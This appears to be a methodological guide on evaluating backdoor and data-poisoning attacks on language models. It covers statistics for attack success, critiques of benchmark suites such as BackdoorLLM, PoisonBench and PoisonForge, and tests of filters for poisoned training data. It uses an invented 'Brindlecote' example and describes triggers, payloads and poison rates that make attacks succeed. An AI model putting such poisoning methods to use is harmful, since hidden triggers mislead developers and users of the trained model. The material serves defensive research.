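Abad and colleagues recommend that papers report the standard deviation, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the runs) and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient of variation is a bad fit for attack success. A defence that leaves 2% success with a standard deviation of 2 points has a coefficient of 100%, while one that leaves 80% with a standard deviation of 20 points has a coefficient of 25%. The first defence is far better and varies far less in percentage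 points, but its coefficient is four times as high.

The usual reason for not repeating experiments is the computing time required. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing for 2,798 experiments, so running each one ten times would have taken over four and a half years.

### Choosing the best result

Suppose an evaluator tries 16 versions of an attack, with one run each. All of them have a true success rate of 40%, and runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will appear to succeed about

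40% + 1.77 × 10 = 58%

of the time. Nothing distinguishes it from the other 15, and a second run would on average return to 40%. With three runs per version, the best mean would still be about 50%.

The same effect can make defences look better than they are. If someone tries 16 settings of a defence, and all of them leave the true rate at 40%, the best one will appear to cut it to about 22%. Abad and colleagues therefore ask researchers who tune one defence to put the same effort into tuning the others. They used default settings for every defence they tested, and say this probably made several look worse than they could be.

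*PoisonForge* reports the best of 16 poisoning configurations for each model, alongside the average over all 16. Most of the gap between the two is real, since some configurations are much stronger than others. But the main results come from one data seed, and their error bars cover only repeated answers from the same trained models. A separate check with three data seeds on three of the models found standard deviations below 7 points, but for averages over four kinds of target content, which smooths out much of the variation. One individual configuration had a result of 63.7% with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Because the best-of-16 figures are selected from results this noisy, they are probably somewhat too high.

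The remedy is to choose the best configuration on one set of runs, then retrain it with new seeds and report only the new results. In *PoisonForge*, a LoRA run took about half an hour on one GPU, so five new runs of the best configuration for each of its 12 models would have needed about 30 GPU-hours, on top of the 275 that the whole study used.

The same problem arises when choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. *Homeopathic Learning* normally reports the success rate at the end of training, but for some results it reports each run's peak and says so. The peak can show whether the model ever learned the backdoor, but it tends to overestimate the attack's success rate in the model a developer would release, because the developer doesn't know the trigger and can't choose the checkpoint where the attack works best.

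Because of sampling noise, even a clean control's highest measured rate will usually exceed its true rate. If the control's true rate of praise for Brindlecote is 35% at each of ten checkpoints, and the evaluator tests each checkpoint on 200 new questions, the highest measured rate will average about 40%. Comparing the poisoned model's peak with the control's final value would count those five points as an effect of the poison.

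It is better to fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint before training. The rule might be to use the last checkpoint, or the one that does best on the developer's own clean validation test. *PoisonForge* always used the sixth epoch, which prevents selection within a run. But it trained for that long to let the poison take full effect, so the rule favours the attacker.

### Comparing runs in pairs

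An evaluator comparing two conditions can often remove much of the variation by pairing the runs. The table shows invented results for five poisoned Brindlecote models before and after a repair method.

| Seed | ASR before | ASR after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 70% | 14 points |
| 2 | 61% | 50% | 11 points |
| 3 | 90% | 79% | 11 points |
| 4 | 72% | 55% | 17 points |
| 5 | 78% | 66% | 12 points |
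| Mean | 77% | 64% | 13 points |

Each repaired model started as the model beside it, so she should analyse the reduction in each row. The reductions have a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, and the 95% interval for their mean runs from 10 to 16 points. If she treated the two columns as unrelated groups instead, the interval would run from −4 to 30 points, and she couldn't rule out that the method does nothing.

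Pairing works here because a model that was badly poisoned before the repair tends to stay that way afterwards. Pairing may help much less when the two conditions require separate training. Adding 250 poisoned examples to a dataset changes the batches, so a poisoned model and a clean control with the same seed can soon diverge. The evaluator can keep them closer by fixing the starting weights and the order of the clean examples, then inserting the poisoned examples into that order. If the paired results are still unrelated, pairing makes the interval slightly wider, so she should choose the analysis before seeing the results.

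### When an attack never succeeds

A result of 0% has uncertainty too, although the formula for the standard error of a proportion gives zero. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

If none of 200 answers contains the payload, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. This assumes the judge never misses a payload. If it catches only 90% of them, the bound rises to about 1.7%.

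When Lelle trained a model with five poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on none of the 60 triggered prompts, and the paper concludes that the model has no functional backdoor. The test can't exclude a success rate of up to 4.9%. A rate that low might be harmless in a prompt-injection filter, because most attempts would fail, but it could be serious if the backdoor made an agent leak a password.

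The bound for one model doesn't apply to a model from another training run. If five training runs all fail to produce a backdoor, the share of runs that would produce one could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that 45% to 5% takes 59 runs, all without a backdoor.

Claims of zero false alarms also need uncertainty estimates. Lelle also built a detector for poisoned models and set its threshold just high enough to flag none of four clean ones. Even if the threshold had come from other data, zero false alarms on four clean models would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 53%. Lelle acknowledges that the clean group is small.

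### Dividing a fixed budget

Every repeat uses computing time that could have gone to another model, trigger or poison count. How many repeats a comparison needs depends on the difference that the evaluator wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two configurations at the 5% significance level, she needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

runs of each. If both the standard deviation and the difference are 10 points, that is 16 runs each, or 17 after an adjustment for the small sample. A 30-point difference needs only two by this formula, but with so few runs she would have no reliable estimate of σ, so three or four would be safer.

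Few studies can run every experiment 17 times, and small differences between single runs mean very little. In one *PoisonForge* comparison, doubling the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20 appeared to cut attack success from 19.6% to 9.0%. *PoisonForge* sensibly suggests that the drop may be due to which examples were drawn.

A two-stage plan uses compute better than giving every configuration the same number of runs. With enough compute for 48 runs, an evaluator could train 16 configurations twice each, then use the remaining 16 runs to train the two most important configurations with eight new seeds each. The first stage shows which choices have large effects, and the second provides the numbers to report. To map a wide range of conditions, one or two runs of each can be enough if the evaluator draws conclusions from the overall pattern and not from individual conditions.

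Evaluators should also assign more runs to the conditions where results vary most, both along the steep part of a dose-response curve and when comparing a poisoned model with its control. For example, if poisoned runs have a standard deviation of 10 points and clean runs have one of 2 points, splitting twelve runs equally gives a standard error of 4.2 points for the difference in means. Using ten poisoned runs and two clean ones reduces it to 3.5 points.

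Test questions usually cost much less than training runs, so it makes sense to use enough of them that they add little to the error. With 200 questions, the error from the choice of questions is at most about 3.5 points. If runs differ by 10 points, more questions would hardly help, and the evaluator should spend the money on another run. If runs differ by only one or two points, as they might once an attack's success rate has levelled off near 100%, the money is better spent on more questions.

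## Choosing a benchmark suite and reading its scores

A benchmark suite is a published package of attacks, data and code. Using one spares an evaluator from designing every experiment herself and lets her compare her results with those of other researchers who ran the same tests. But she also inherits every choice the suite's developers made, including some they mention only in an appendix.

A complete suite specifies the clean data, the poisoned examples, the training recipe, the test prompts and the scoring method. Users still have to choose the models and the number of training runs, and judge whether the attacker the suite assumes resembles anyone who could access their data.

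OpenBackdoor, a 2022 toolkit, covers text classifiers, where an attack succeeds if the model outputs the label the attacker chose. Later suites had to define success for free text, and their definitions differ considerably.

### BackdoorLLM

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) assembles eight attacks from four families. Five of the attacks poison training data. Of the other three, BadEdit edits a model's weights, TA² alters its internal activations, and BadChain puts corrupted worked examples in the prompt. Only the five data-poisoning attacks concern post-training data.

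The researchers ran the five data attacks mainly on four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. All five attacks use the same three phrases.

| Attack | Trigger |
|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" at a random position |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" at the start |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" at the start |
| MTBA | One of the three phrases, chosen at random |
| CTBA | All three phrases in one prompt |

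The attack names can mislead. A VPI score from this suite isn't a replication of the original Virtual Prompt Injection result, because both the trigger and the payload have changed. In the original attack by Yan and colleagues, the trigger was a topic, but here it is a phrase placed in front of instructions on any subject. The suite's published examples of the payload, "sentiment steering", contain the insult "You are stupid".

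The datasets are small. For steering and refusal, the researchers took 500 training and 200 test instructions from Alpaca. For harmful compliance, they paired 400 harmful requests containing the trigger with compliant answers and 400 without it with refusals, so half the training data was poisoned. They fine-tuned with LoRA for five epochs. The results below are for triggered prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

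| Payload | Unmodified model | BadNets | VPI | Sleeper | MTBA | CTBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment label | 53.7% | 100% | 95.5% | 98.8% | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| Sentiment steering | 1.5% | 65.0% | 13.8% | 5.1% | 18.6% | 63.3% |
| Refusal | 0.2% | 94.5% | 99.0% | 54.9% | 89.9% | 82.2% |
| Harmful compliance | 26.3% | 87.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% | 83.8% | 84.9% |

The first row has the highest scores, but more than half of each score was already present before the attack. Sleeper's low steering score is harder to explain. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that a year isn't distinctive enough to work as a trigger, yet the same attack reached 98.8% with another payload. It is also somewhat unclear what the trigger was, because their examples of successful steering and refusal contain "Current year 2023".

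The unmodified model is also a poor control, because fine-tuning alone might have made the poisoned models more compliant. Without the trigger, they complied with 27% to 38% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the unmodified model.

The baseline may also rest on very few prompts. The unmodified model's two compliance rates, 21.05% and 26.32%, match 4 and 5 out of 19, and neither is possible with the 120 test prompts the paper describes. If the researchers did use 19 prompts, the true rate behind the 26% could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 51%.

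The May 2025 version also tests seven defences. One uses GPT-4 to spot prompts that contain a trigger, and it struggled with the refusal attacks. The table shows attack success under each of the other six defences, averaged over the five attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Defence | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
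| Quantization: storing the weights less precisely | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning: removing half the weights | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Choosing the best temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen: replacing suspicious tokens | 0.09% as published | 42.2% |
| CROW: training for consistency between layers | 4.7% | 85.6% |

The 84.2% in the last column corrects the undefended rate of 96.1% printed in the paper's defence table. All five numbers behind the printed average repeat the sentiment-label results from the main table. Five of the defences seem to remove 10 to 13 points when compared with 96.1%, but none of them changes the rate by more than 1.5 points when compared with 84.2%. The corrected figure also fits the paper's text, which mentions defences that made the attack more successful, whereas no defence does so relative to the printed undefended rates.

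CleanGen's refusal figure also needs checking. With 200 test prompts, each success adds 0.5 percentage points, so individual results such as 0.03% and 0.13% are impossible. They may be fractions mislabelled as percentages. If so, CleanGen's average is about 9%, and CROW did better.

The temperature result is less useful than it looks. The researchers searched for the best temperature for each payload and chose 3.0 for refusal, a setting at which a model probably writes nonsense. They measured quality by perplexity, but the values with this defence match the undefended ones to two decimal places, so the measure evidently doesn't depend on the text that the model generates at that temperature.

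### PoisonBench

Fu and colleagues built PoisonBench to test the effects of poisoned preference data. They ran supervised fine-tuning on clean data for 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, then trained each model with DPO for one epoch on data that contained the poison. The standard trigger is "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

The suite has two attacks. Content injection is meant to make the model mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration. The researchers poisoned 3% of the preference dataset HH-RLHF, about 4,800 pairs, by having GPT-4o-mini work the target into the preferred response. Alignment deterioration is meant to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. The researchers swapped the labels on 5% of another preference dataset, UltraFeedback, or about 3,100 pairs. They chose pairs that differed in the targeted quality but were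 about equally good overall, which makes the swap harder to notice.

For content injection, the scores are

attack success = f(trigger) − f(clean),

stealth score = 1 − |f(no trigger) − f(clean)|,

where f is the share of responses that mention the target, and "clean" refers to the clean control. For alignment deterioration, the average score r from a reward model takes the place of f, and attack success is the loss, r(clean) − r(trigger).

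The two kinds of attack success look alike in the tables but have different units. Llama-3.1-8B has an attack success of 57.7 for helpfulness, which means that its average score fell from 64.1 to 6.4, not that 57.7% of its answers were unhelpful.

The stealth score for content injection is almost bound to be close to 100, because clean models mentioned a target in at most 38 of 8,552 test responses and a poisoned model loses stealth only as fast as it starts mentioning the target without the trigger. Llama-2-13B scored 83.8 for Starbucks even though it mentioned Starbucks in about 16% of responses without the trigger, compared with 25% with it, so much of the effect was a general bias rather than a backdoor. The suite's overall score is average attack success multiplied by average stealth, and the multiplication lowers this model's score only from 12.0 to 11.1. The rate of untriggered mentions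 would be more informative than the stealth score.

Average attack success for content injection ranged from 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9% for Qwen-1.5-14B. How models rank in resistance to poisoning depends on the trigger. Here is the attack success for Tesla with seven triggers.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you think?" (standard) | 5.6% | 64.8% |
| "please" | 6.7% | 3.4% |
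| A row of dots | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| "think" | 56.8% | 87.7% |
| "take a nap" | 84.5% | 95.6% |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| "SUDO" | 96.6% | 99.4% |

Llama-3-8B looks resistant with the standard trigger but has almost no resistance with "SUDO". When the trigger is "please" or a row of dots, Qwen becomes more resistant than Llama.

The training stage matters just as much. When Fu and colleagues poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data instead, average attack success on Phi-2 rose from 3.6% to 86.4%, and the other two models they tested exceeded 95%. They consider this stage less suitable for a benchmark because the attack works too well to distinguish between the models. That is a fair reason for the design, but it means a low PoisonBench score is no reassurance about a developer's supervised data.

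### PoisonBench's findings on dose and unseen triggers

Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a log-linear relation,

log f = a × r + b,

where r is the poison rate as a fraction. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, a is 143.37 and b is −7.41, so each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency of mentions by about 4.2. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. The equation points the other way. At a poison rate of 1%, or about 1,600 pairs, it predicts that the model will mention Tesla in only 0.25% of responses.

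The equation is also unreliable at higher rates. For Llama-3-8B and Trump, it predicts a frequency of 189% at a 3% poison rate. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, it fits the logarithms well (R² = 0.97) but predicts 6.5% at the rate where the main experiment found 65%. A curve that levels off below 100% would be better.

The experiment on unseen triggers is more convincing. The researchers added "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" to the poisoned pairs and 2022 or 2023 to the clean ones, then tested the models on years in neither set. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It stayed low for the later, unseen years, at 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. The model had apparently learned something like "2024 or later" rather than two particular strings. The effect was weaker with version numbers, where the scores were 50 and 54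 on the trained triggers, about 56 on later versions and 63 on earlier ones.

Fu and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently after release. The attacker taught the model a rule about dates, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model judged whether it was still in training.

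PoisonBench tests four defences. A filter that kept only the top 10% of the preference data cut Llama-3-8B's loss of helpfulness from 48.0 to 8.4 points. Comparing this result with a model trained on a random 10% would separate the effect of the filter's selection from the effect of having less poison. Screening the model's outputs for unsafe content left the loss almost unchanged at 47.5 points. Two repair methods removed nearly all mentions of the targets, but one requires the trigger and the other the poisoned examples.

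### PoisonForge

*PoisonForge*, published in May 2026, uses the task itself as the trigger. The attacker picks a task, such as writing a poem from a title, and wants the model to mention a particular entity whenever it does that task. The developers fine-tuned 12 models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones.

The ordinary examples come from 20 other tasks, so every poem in the training data contains the payload. The poison rate is about 1% overall but 100% for the task under attack. The attack would be harder if the developer already had a few hundred clean poems.

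The poisoned examples vary along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Kind of entity | Year, animal, location or name |
| Mode | A fixed word, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as Central American countries |
| Mentions per example | One or five |
| Length of response | 100, 500 or 1,000 words |

With length fixed at 500 words, the other three dimensions combine into 16 configurations, and each model's mean and maximum attack success are calculated over these. Mistral-7B has a mean of 25.9% and a maximum of 57.1%, while Qwen-3-8B has a mean of 46.5% and a maximum of 91.5%. The average of the 12 models' means is 38.8%, and the maximum exceeds 70% for 11 of them. The mean is closer to what an attacker would get from a configuration picked at random. The maximum is more relevant to an attacker who can try all 16 first, though choosing the highest of 16 results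 inflates it somewhat.

The dimensions also interact. With five mentions per example, years worked better as a category (77.9%) than as one fixed year (64.5%), but one fixed name worked far better (50.4%) than names as a category (12.7%). The poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models wrote 39 different years on average, so they had learned to mention years in general.

With a single mention of a fixed word, attack success fell from 33.7% for 100-word examples to 11.4% for 1,000-word examples. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because in a follow-up on Qwen-2-7B, putting the year in the first fifth of each 1,000-word example raised success from 13.2% to 45.6%.

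The scoring is simple word matching, which needs a baseline when the word is common. The fixed animal word is "birds", which a clean model might well use in a poem. According to *PoisonForge*, the models never mentioned the entities before fine-tuning, but that check covers the other tasks, where birds are less likely to come up.

The paper's figure of less than 0.5% spillover is an average over all models. Two models averaged above 1.3%, and the worst configuration reached 6.6%.

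The most useful ablation for a developer varies the loss scope, meaning which tokens the model learns to predict. By default, the suite trains models only on the responses. Training three models on the instructions as well reduced mean attack success from 38.6% to 17.7%. The drop ranged from 7 points for Gemma-2-9B to 33 points for Qwen-2-7B, which ended at 4.4%. *PoisonForge* attributes this to dilution, because most of what the model learns from an instruction is unrelated to the payload.

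The paper suggests loss scope as a simple mitigation. Before adopting it, a developer should check that the model still learns its legitimate tasks equally well, since a change that reduces learning overall would also reduce learning of the poison. Full fine-tuning may likewise have had a lower attack success rate than LoRA (4.7% versus 43.1%) because the model learned less overall. Its learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the learning rate.

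Each headline result comes from a single training run, because the suite's three repeats cover only the sampling of answers.

The developers also tried to predict whether attack success would be high, medium or low without training a model. A classifier trained on the poem task was right 71% of the time on models left out of its training data, but only 48% and 38% of the time on two story-writing tasks. The story-writing figures rose to 75% and 83% when the developers added input length as a feature and trained on two tasks to predict the third. With only three tasks, though, input length does little more than identify the task. A fourth task had the longest inputs but a higher average success rate than the task with the next-longest inputs.

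### Comparing the suites

The first column of the table covers only BackdoorLLM's data-poisoning attacks.

| | BackdoorLLM | PoisonBench | PoisonForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO after clean fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Payload | Wrong label, insult, refusal or harmful compliance | Mention of a target, or lower quality | Mention of an entity |
| Trigger | Three phrases, alone or combined | One ordinary question | The task itself |
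| Scoring | Success rate with and without the trigger | Change in mentions or reward score | Word matching |
| Control | Unmodified model | Same training without poison | Original model, for general ability and spillover |
| Training seeds | No repeats reported | No repeats reported | One, with three on a subset |
| Defences | Seven | Four | None, apart from the loss-scope test |

PoisonBench has the best control of the three suites, and only PoisonForge includes any repeated training. An evaluator using any of them could train a clean control and repeat training with a few extra seeds for the results she cares about most.

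*ToxScreen*, a newer suite by Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), is better designed in some respects. In July 2026 they released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and they trained a matching clean model for every configuration. They used poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, though most of the models are at 10%. The suite is meant mainly to test whether a defender who has the finished model, but not its training data, can recover the trigger.

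Their simplest method worked best. They inserted the true trigger and about 24,000 random tokens into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked these candidates by attack success. The true trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But a real defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't add it to the list, and a search of single tokens would miss a trigger phrase such as "the year is 2027".

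The 2025 version of BackdoorLLM varies the poison rate and evaluates defences, and PoisonForge includes a small test at 2%, although Hughes and colleagues also write that both suites do neither. Evaluators should check a suite's current version rather than rely on a competitor's summary.

### Why findings on model size differ

In BackdoorLLM, larger models resist one attack better but are more vulnerable to another. Fu and colleagues found that whether vulnerability rises or falls with model size depends on the model family, and *PoisonForge* reports no significant relationship between size and vulnerability. These results are compatible because the experiments measure different things.

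BadEdit, which changes a model's weights directly, worked on 99.5% of film reviews with GPT-2 but 60.7% with Llama-3-8B. The original study developed the attack on GPT-2, and Li, Huang and colleagues kept those settings, so the larger models may have needed different ones. The result doesn't obviously apply to poisoned data.

The opposite trend in BadChain depends heavily on how one defines success. Its corrupted examples show the model how to solve a maths problem and then multiply the answer by 2.1.

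| Model | Accuracy without the attack | Adds the false step | Gives the attacker's exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 82.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 50.0% | 94.7% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.9% | 96.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 99.2% | 84.4% |

The model must find the correct answer before it can give the attacker's exact answer, and larger models are better at mathematics. The share of responses with the false step rises much less.

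Pooling results across model families can also hide a trend within one family. The table below shows average attack success for Qwen models of the same sizes in two suites.

| Parameters | PoisonBench, Qwen-2.5 | PoisonForge, Qwen-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 15.7% | 30.1% |
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 37.1% |
| 14 billion | 78.3% | 52.2% |
| 32 billion | 54.0% | 47.6% |

In both suites, attack success rises with model size up to 14 billion parameters and then falls, even though the suites test different training stages and payloads. The drop at 32 billion could be chance, because most of these results come from only one training run each. PoisonForge's overall correlation combines this family with four others and sorts the models into just three size groups, which makes a trend like this easy to miss. Bowen and colleagues accounted for differences between families and found that larger models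 were more vulnerable to two of their three payloads.

A developer choosing between two sizes of the same model should therefore compare those two models with her own recipe.

### When a suite is enough

A benchmark suite is enough for answering questions about a method, such as whether a new defence beats an older one on the same attacks or whether the evaluator's own code reproduces a published result. It can also screen defences quickly, since one that fails against an easy attack probably isn't worth a more demanding test.

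Assessing a particular developer's risk usually requires a custom experiment. None of these suites resembles the Brindlecote case, where a contractor wants the model to respond to a phrase with praise. PoisonBench has the closest payload, but it poisons preference pairs and counts mentions rather than praise. Fu and colleagues classified the Qwen-1.5-14B responses that mentioned Tesla and found that 56% were positive, 35% neutral and 9% negative, so counting every mention as praise would greatly overstate the attack's success.

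The evaluator can still save work by starting from a suite's code. She first reproduces one published result. She then replaces the suite's clean data with the developer's, then the payload and its judge, and finally the training recipe, training a new clean control at each step. If attack success falls from 85% to 30% when she switches to the developer's data, the suite's clean data was making the attack more effective.

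### How defences become fitted to a suite

A good score on a suite becomes weaker evidence once researchers have used the suite for a while, because developers adjust their defences until the score improves, and some of the adjustments work only on that suite's attacks. In BackdoorLLM's temperature search, for example, the best setting was 0.5 for harmful compliance and 3.0 for refusal, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't know which to use.

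A defence can be fitted to the payload as easily as to the settings. BackdoorLLM's refusal attack always aims for nearly the same sentence, whereas the answers in harmful compliance all differ. Li, Huang and colleagues think this is why defences work so much better against the refusal attack. A developer who tuned and tested a defence on refusal alone would get an excellent score, but the defence might not work against any other payload.

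The usual precaution of tuning on some attacks and testing on others is not enough in this suite, because MTBA and CTBA reuse the triggers of the other three. A defence that had learned to recognise the trigger "BadMagic" would do well on CTBA even if it had never been tuned on CTBA. Developers need to hold out the trigger phrases themselves, and preferably a payload and a range of poison rates too. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which detectors' performance was highly sensitive to the strength of the poisoning.

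Evaluators can also keep the test data secret. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how a US intelligence research programme tested detectors on hidden data and posted the results on a public leaderboard. This prevents developers from studying the test cases, although anyone who can submit repeatedly still learns which version scores higher. Even with hidden data, a good result may not carry over to other kinds of model. The same paper reports that techniques that worked for image recognition often failed for language, and that teams had to do substantial work to adapt them.

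Most evaluators can do a small-scale version of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence cuts average attack success to 4% on BackdoorLLM's five attacks. The evaluator trains three new models, each with a trigger phrase of her own, and checks that the undefended attacks succeed about as often as the suite's. With the defence applied, the new attacks succeed 12%, 47% and 60% of the time. The 4% was mostly a result of fitting the defence to the suite's attacks. She has to freeze the defence's settings before she trains the new models. If its developers then retune it on her three phrases, she will need three new ones.

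## Testing filters that remove suspected examples

A filter gives each training example a suspicion score and removes every example that scores above a threshold. Filtering happens before training, so a developer who finds the poison at this stage avoids the cost of training a poisoned model. But a filter also removes some clean examples, and when poison is rare, most of the examples it removes may be clean.

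The quality filtering that developers already do offers little protection against poison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published poison datasets and their clean counterparts through quality filters like those developers use on pretraining data. The share of text that passed the filters never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points between a poisoned dataset and its clean counterpart, and in some cases more of the poisoned text passed.

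### Precision when poison is rare

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are in fact poisoned. It depends on both rates and on the base rate b, which is the poisoned share of the whole dataset:

precision = (TPR × b) ÷ (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)).

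The base rate for Brindlecote is 0.25%. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the 250 poisoned examples.

| | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples flagged | 225 of 250 | 225 of 250 |
| Clean examples flagged | 998 of 99,750 | 100 of 99,750 |
| Precision | 18% | 69% |
| Poisoned examples left | 25 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.945 | 0.950 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter flags about 1,223 examples, more than four in five of which are clean. Its accuracy, the share of all examples it classifies correctly, obscures this because it is still 99.0%. A filter that flagged nothing would have a higher accuracy, 99.75%.

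The area under the ROC curve also hides the difference in precision. The curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, and the areas in the table come from joining each filter's one known point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines. The two areas are almost identical, although one filter's precision is nearly four times the other's. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) points out that calculating precision from an ROC curve requires knowing the base rate.

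*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events, and measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to an FPR that users could tolerate. Some researchers use the area under a precision-recall curve instead. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this measure isn't generally better and can favour improvements in groups where positive examples are more common. The simplest solution is to report the TPR at a few low FPRs, with the precision that each would give at a realistic poison rate.

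*Dos and Don'ts* also warns that precision misleads when the test data contains more attacks than the real data would. A recent filter shows how large the effect can be. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine each example's gradient, the adjustment it would make to the weights of the model's output layer. They break the gradient into its main directions and measure how evenly its strength is spread over the 16 strongest:

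score = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) ÷ log 16,

where pⱼ is direction j's share of the total strength. The score runs from 0, when one direction dominates, to 1, when all are equal. Poisoned examples tend to score higher, perhaps because they have to teach the ordinary task and the response to the trigger at once.

At a poison rate of 10%, GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. On WebQA, a dataset of about 3,400 questions, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 71.5% for a rare-word trigger, which implies a precision of 56% and an FPR of about 9%. With the same error rates, its precision would be below 3% at Brindlecote's poison rate. On another dataset, FreebaseQA, GradSentry raised so few false alarms that its precision at Brindlecote's rate would still be above 80%.

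### When the dataset has no poison

Most datasets a developer screens may contain no poison. The Brindlecote filter would then flag about 1,000 of 100,000 clean examples at an FPR of 1%, or 100 at 0.1%, with a precision of zero either way. The developer can't easily tell from the number of flags whether there was an attack, since a slightly higher FPR on clean data would also produce 1,223 flags.

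An evaluator should therefore run every filter on unpoisoned data. Zhao and colleagues did this with GradSentry and two filters that sort examples into clusters and discard the suspicious ones. The table shows the share of clean data each filter kept.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 79.5% | 52.5% | 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 66.2% | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 56.8% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
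| NQ | 91.2% | 91.7% | 99.4% |

GraCeFul discarded nearly half of the WebQA dataset when none of it was poisoned. Zhao and colleagues suggest that clustering methods may force some examples into an abnormal group even when every example is clean. A test on poisoned data alone would have missed this problem, since GraCeFul's recall and F1 score imply that it flagged no clean examples when 10% of the dataset carried the rare-word trigger.

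The developer can limit the damage by having people read the flagged examples instead of deleting them automatically. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) recommends this for its detector of poisoned documents, because false alerts outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. For Brindlecote, reviewers would read 1,223 examples to find 225 poisoned ones. That is feasible, but it helps only if they can recognise the poison.

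### Retraining on the filtered data

A filter's detection rate doesn't show what the model will learn from the poisoned examples that remain. On WebQA, GraCeFul missed 39 of the 340 examples with the rare-word trigger, yet the attack never succeeded after training on the filtered data. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a study of systems that recognise spoken commands, tested a filter with much higher recall. It removed 99% of the poison but left 54 poisoned examples, and a few dozen were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply.

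Souly and colleagues found that attack success often depends on the number of poisoned examples, so the same TPR can be high enough against one attack and too low against another. In the invented dose-response results for Brindlecote, 25 poisoned examples had almost no effect and 250 gave 85% success. A filter that catches 90% would stop an attacker who planted 250 examples, since 25 would remain, but not one who planted 2,500, since 250 would remain. However, the evaluator can't rely on the curve alone to predict the success rate after filtering, because the examples a filter misses aren't a random sample of the poison and may be more or less potent than average.

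She has to retrain and needs several models for comparison. The results here are invented. In practice, each row would be an average over several runs.

| Training set | Poisoned examples | Praise with the trigger | Appliance questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 250 | 85% | 79% |
| Filtered | 25 | 37% | 77% |
| Same number removed at random | 247 | 84% | 79% |
| Clean control | 0 | 35% | 80% |
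| Clean control, filtered | 0 | 35% | 78% |

Removing 1,223 examples at random hardly weakens the attack, so the filter's benefit comes from removing the right examples, not from shrinking the dataset. Random removal doesn't lower the score on ordinary questions, but filtering lowers it by two points, even in the clean control. The filter must therefore be discarding unusually useful clean examples.

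*TraceGuard* (2026) studies filters for models that handle images and text. It reports recall and false positive rate on 19 poisoned datasets, then attack success and ordinary performance after training.

An evaluator can also introduce filtering errors deliberately to see which kind does more harm. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) did this for inoculation prompting, which adds a special instruction to suspect training examples so that the model is less likely to misbehave when the instruction is absent. Missed examples increased the unwanted behaviour at every error rate tested, while false alarms changed it much less. For a filter that deletes examples, the evaluator would also have to measure how much false alarms reduce the model's useful abilities.

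### Insider Training

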